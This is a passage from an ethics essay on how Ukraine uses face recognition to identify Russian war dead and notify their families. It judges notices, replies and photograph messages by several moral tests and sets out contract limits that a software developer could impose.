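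This argument is weakest on sanctions, which also pressure a government partly by making civilians' lives harder. Espindola replies that losing part of a right is very different from being the target of psychological aggression. A stronger reply might be that sanctions spread their burden over a whole population, while the photograph text puts a heavy one on a woman who has just lost her son.

Espindola's third objection treats spreading pictures and using grief together, so he does not say how he would judge a message without a picture. His reasoning is much stronger against the photograph, because the mother has a claim to the news but no need to see the corpse unless she asks. Early in the essay he says that the second and third objections make wartime face recognition impermissible, but at the end he says that whether its benefits outweigh the later risks depends on the context.

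### Taking one purpose away

The counterfactual test has two questions. Would the sender still send this message, in this form, if the pressure had no effect? Would he still send it if it helped nobody? A yes to the first and a no to the second suggests that he sends it to help people.

The answer is often less clear when motives are mixed. Suppose a notice takes the ministry 10 units of effort, and the ministry values the help at 6 and the pressure at 7. It sends the notice because the total of 13 is more than 10, but neither purpose alone would be enough. If it valued the help at 12 and the pressure at 15, it would send the notice for either purpose. Under the test, the first case has no main purpose and the second has two sufficient ones. In practice nobody knows the numbers, and an official can claim that he would have written anyway.

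The questions work better on the parts of a message than on the whole. The mother cannot collect the body if the ministry takes out the name of the morgue, but she does not need the call to protest. The photograph is harder to judge, because it can prove who the man was, but a document or a tattoo can often do that too. The ministry's "Look for Your Own" channel provides some evidence that senders can do without such pictures. Akin and Dufalla report that by the end of March 2022 the channel had largely replaced images of the dead with identity papers or recent pictures from social media.

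Some messages, such as an invitation to surrender, have no part that can be removed. The test then shows only that the two purposes are inseparable, so the developer has to look at what the message does for the recipient.

### Whether the recipient is better placed to choose

JAMnews describes Elena Pisakina, whose 19-year-old son Roman disappeared two days into a combat mission. Three months later his unit declared him dead, on a certificate stating that nobody had found his body. A notice that named a morgue would have given her the chance to bury him, which her own state had not. Families may also be able to claim 10 to 15 million roubles once the authorities declare a soldier dead, so reliable news affects practical decisions as well as mourning.

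A call to protest also gives a mother another option, but a dangerous one, and a ministry in Kyiv that urges her to protest does not share the danger. Police in Shakhty detained the local coordinator of The Missing Regiment, the relatives' movement, when she picked up a package containing its flag and some T-shirts.

Skerker (2023), in *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, helps explain why the photograph can leave her worse placed to choose even though it is accurate. He defines a manipulator as someone who deliberately provokes an emotion to hamper a person's thinking and steer her towards a particular end. He accepts that people are never purely rational and that manipulation can serve a person's own interests, but he is suspicious of it when it works through fear, hatred or resentment, because those feelings are hard to control.

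The result depends on what the message is compared with. Even the photograph text may leave the mother better off than silence would, since she at least learns where her son is. But it gives her hardly anything more than the plain text does, and it makes it harder for her to think. The fair comparison is with the best message the sender could have sent, because otherwise a state could excuse almost any cruelty by including one useful fact.

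The test can also lead to paternalism. A developer that asks what would be good for a grieving stranger may decide that she is better off not knowing, as some Russian officials seem to have done.

### Whether the recipient asked

Only the reply clearly passes the consent test. The test is easy to apply because the ministry either has a request from the mother or does not. It also lets her keep some control over when she hears the news.

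A person's request for information covers the answer but not everything that comes with it. A page for Russian families by Ukraine's Coordination Headquarters for the Treatment of Prisoners of War offers news of captured, missing and dead soldiers. It also has a message for anyone whose relative is still fighting, "here is your chance to save their life", and refers them to the surrender project. A woman searching for a missing son may therefore find an appeal about another son who is still fighting, which she did not ask for but may be glad to see.

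A dishonest sender can also use a person's request as an opening to pressure them. The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia blackmails the desperate families of Ukrainian POWs* describes a Russian Telegram channel that offers to pass letters to Ukrainian prisoners. Families write in willingly, so they have consented to the first message, but the pressure starts once they are in contact.

Requiring people to ask first would leave others with no help at all. A mother who believes her son is safe in barracks has no reason to ask whether he is dead, and a mother who is frightened may not dare to ask.

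### Whether a neutral body could deliver the news

The channel test favours the Agency notice, because the Red Cross has nothing to gain from the mother's politics. Families do use it. Vedomosti's *МККК получил более 300 000 запросов о поиске пропавших в украинском конфликте* (2026) reports more than 300,000 requests to find missing people between March 2022 and the end of October 2026.

But a neutral body can pass on only the information a state gives it, and that information reaches soldiers' families mainly through another state. The Kyiv Independent reports that confirming the capture of a Ukrainian soldier can take three to four months and depends entirely on Russia providing the details. *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that about 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners face prosecution. One captive's wife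 says that whenever families find a relative, Russia moves him and they lose contact again.

Those problems concern Ukrainians in Russian hands. For the Russian dead, Ukraine has the information and can send it promptly, but Moscow controls the last step, telling the family. The test should therefore be whether the news is likely to reach the family in a reasonable time, not merely whether a neutral office exists. If the official route has failed, there is good reason to send a plain text, but not to add a photograph.

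### Accepting the same message from the other side

In 2022 and 2023, Russia made a similar appeal to the families of captured Ukrainians, telling them that Kyiv was doing nothing to free their relatives and urging them to protest in the streets, according to Petro Yatsenko, a spokesman for the headquarters that runs Ukraine's tracing service. He considers this part of a strategy to destabilise the country. Yet the tracing service also urged Russian families to press their own authorities. Ukraine can fairly object that Russia's claims were false, but that objection doesn't apply to the act of urging families to press their government.

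Later Russian methods were far worse. Callers ordered Karina Remez, whose husband was a prisoner, to blow up a communications tower, and she heard screams in the background. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Using Families of Ukrainian POWs in Psychological Pressure Campaign* reports a milder scheme, which Ukraine's human rights ombudsman condemned in May 2026. Russian contacts offered to help relatives with prisoner exchanges if they sent officials ready-made letters accusing Kyiv of blocking the prisoners' release, then demanded photographs as proof. US Army Colonel Liam Collins, quoted in Task & Purpose, describes texts telling Ukrainian families, "Your son is killed in action". When worried relatives called the soldiers, the cluster of active phones revealed their position to Russian artillery.

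These cases all involve lies, threats or killing, so condemning them does not settle how to judge a true notice. A closer, hypothetical case is one in which Russia sends a Ukrainian mother an accurate photograph of her son's corpse and urges her to protest against mobilisation. Few of Ukraine's supporters would consider this a kindness, but most would probably accept a text from Russia that only told her where the body was.

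This test will seem unfair to people who think a victim of aggression may do things that an aggressor may not. They would reject the Russian message because of the invasion, whatever form the message took. Their objection has some force when an individual is judging one war, but less when a developer is setting a rule that will also apply to its next customer. The law of war likewise binds both sides equally.

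### The four versions compared

The table assumes that the match is correct and that the mother has not already heard.

| Test | Agency notice | Reply | Plain text | Photograph text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Grief is mostly a side effect | Grief is mostly a side effect | Disputed, but little avoidable distress | Distress is a means, and much of it is avoidable |
| Counterfactual | Ukraine must send it anyway | Every part helps her | Every part helps her | The appeal adds no help, and the picture adds little |
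| Recipient | Better placed, if the news arrives | Better placed | Better placed than with silence | Worse placed than with the plain text |
| Consent | No request, but the expected route | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Channel | Passes | Direct, but she chose it | Passes only if the official route has failed | A failed route does not excuse the additions |
| Reversal | Acceptable | Acceptable | Probably acceptable | Unacceptable to most people |

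Simply counting how many tests each text passes would be a mistake. The photograph text does badly on several tests, all because the ministry added things the mother did not need. The plain text fails the consent test, but when Moscow is hiding the death, telling her about it matters more than the lack of consent.

The ministry's motives hardly affect these judgments. A kind but clumsy official who sends the picture because he thinks the mother will want proof deserves less blame than a propagandist, but she receives the same message. A cynical official who sends an Agency notice in the hope of causing unrest still gives her what Ukraine owes her. So a developer that cannot find out why an official is writing can still judge what he sends, whether the mother asked for it and which route he used.

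### Truth, authority and trust

One objection is that truthful information is not coercion. Kiener defines coercion as force or threats, and by that definition even the photograph text coerces nobody. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that information warfare within the limits of just war theory lets a state pursue good ends without the destruction of full-scale fighting. If a harsh message helps end an invasion sooner, sparing the mother may lead to other people's deaths.

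Skerker partly supports this view. He finds the Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, largely unproblematic because it gives foreign audiences accurate news under its own name. But he adds that nobody forces the broadcasts on them, and that listeners can weigh the risks before they tune in. That reasoning supports the reply, or a website where families can search for their dead, better than an unrequested text. He also holds that an accurate message with a just purpose can be wrong if its side effects are disproportionate.

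The appeal to lives saved needs some arithmetic:

expected lives saved = chance of shortening the war × days saved × deaths per day

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people die each day and the messages have a one in a thousand chance of ending the war a day sooner. They would save 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 lives on average, which could justify a good deal of distress. But the photograph itself can be justified only by the extra chance it adds to sending the text alone. If it raises the chance by a tenth, it saves 0.02 lives on average, and if it makes families angrier at Ukraine than at Moscow, it may lead to more deaths. Nobody has good enough evidence to estimate the real figures.

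Another objection is that a developer has no standing to overrule a lawful government. Skerker argues that national leaders must decide what their country's security requires, and that their subordinates may generally act on lawful orders even when the leaders turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason for a developer to defer to Ukraine on whether weakening Russian support for the war is a legitimate aim.

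This reason to defer is weaker for the photograph. A supplier, unlike a soldier, is not under orders, and a ministry can still write a letter if a company declines to help. Refusing to provide face search is closer to a veto, because officials may have no other way to identify a man without papers. Skerker himself wants senior officers to review messages likely to provoke hatred or fear, and wants militaries to avoid operations in unfamiliar settings if they have too few analysts to forecast the side effects. A developer can ask for the same precautions without claiming to know more about the war than the military does.

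Humanitarian workers could object from the opposite direction that taking part in any psychological operation destroys trust in their work. If families suspect that news of the dead is being used as a weapon, they may ignore true notices or stop asking about missing relatives. Pro-government Russian outlets already claim that The Missing Regiment is a Ukrainian project collecting relatives' data for extortion, and every tracing service with a political aim makes such claims easier to believe.

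The word "destroys" is too strong, though. Russian families kept writing to "I Want to Find" although its political aim was public, and Ukrainian families use the Russian letter channel despite the blackmail. But this is poor evidence of trust, because desperate people will use a service they distrust. The objection is strongest against mixing the two purposes in a neutral channel. The Central Tracing Agency should pass on news of a death but never an appeal, because both sides must keep trusting it with names.

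### What a developer can do

A developer that refuses outright avoids taking part, but the refusal can hurt the families. Without face search, some of the dead would remain unidentified. Refusing to draft the letter would neither harm nor protect the mother much, because an official would write it himself in ten minutes. Refusal is easiest to defend for a part that only adds pressure, such as a closing appeal that plays on her grief.

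A developer can also allow the whole use. That makes sense for the Agency notice and the reply, where delay would mostly hurt the family. But the developer then has no agreed ground for objecting when a photograph appears, and the next government can cite the precedent.

Limiting the form suits the death notice best. The contract could permit the name, the date, the place and instructions for claiming the body, and forbid pictures of the corpse unless a relative asks for one. It could also ban appeals in the same message. This is close to Akin and Dufalla's proposal. The ministry gives up whatever influence the picture would have had, and some families will not believe a text without a picture. Officials can also attach a picture after the software produces the message, so enforcing the rule requires a way to detect this.

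A developer could also require its customer, the ministry, to use a neutral channel first. The ministry would report each confirmed name through its National Information Bureau, wait perhaps 60 days, and only then write to the family directly. Waiting prolongs the uncertainty that the notice is supposed to end, and the ministry may never learn whether Moscow passed the news on. The ministry could instead send the mother a short message saying that it has information about her son and that she may ask for it. That gives her a choice, but many mothers would guess the news at once, and the message would look like the approaches that Russian blackmailers make to Ukrainian families.

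A second form, filled in after each match to record how it was used, would fill the gap in Clearview's controls. The form should list the message's recipient, any attachment, how it was sent, and whether the family had asked. Skerker worries that militaries will never officially record the side effects of influence operations, so nobody will answer for them. But if the log leaked, it could get Russian families into trouble for being in contact with Ukraine. The ministry should therefore keep the relatives' names and give the developer only totals and message types, although these are harder to check.

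A review date makes a permission expire unless both sides renew it. This matters because a service can change once it has an audience. Akin and Dufalla found that "Look for Your Own" had come to post mainly news about the war to almost a million followers, who had joined to find their relatives. At each review, the developer could look at false matches, complaints and whether the official route had improved. One risk is that permission lapses during a war and families stop hearing about their relatives. Another is that renewal becomes a formality. The first risk would be smaller if only the permission for direct messages expired and identification continued.

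An invitation to surrender or a warning to leave a street puts pressure on people whatever limits are placed on its form. For these messages, the log and the review have to cover whether the army afterwards held its fire along the escape route and treated soldiers who surrendered as it had promised.
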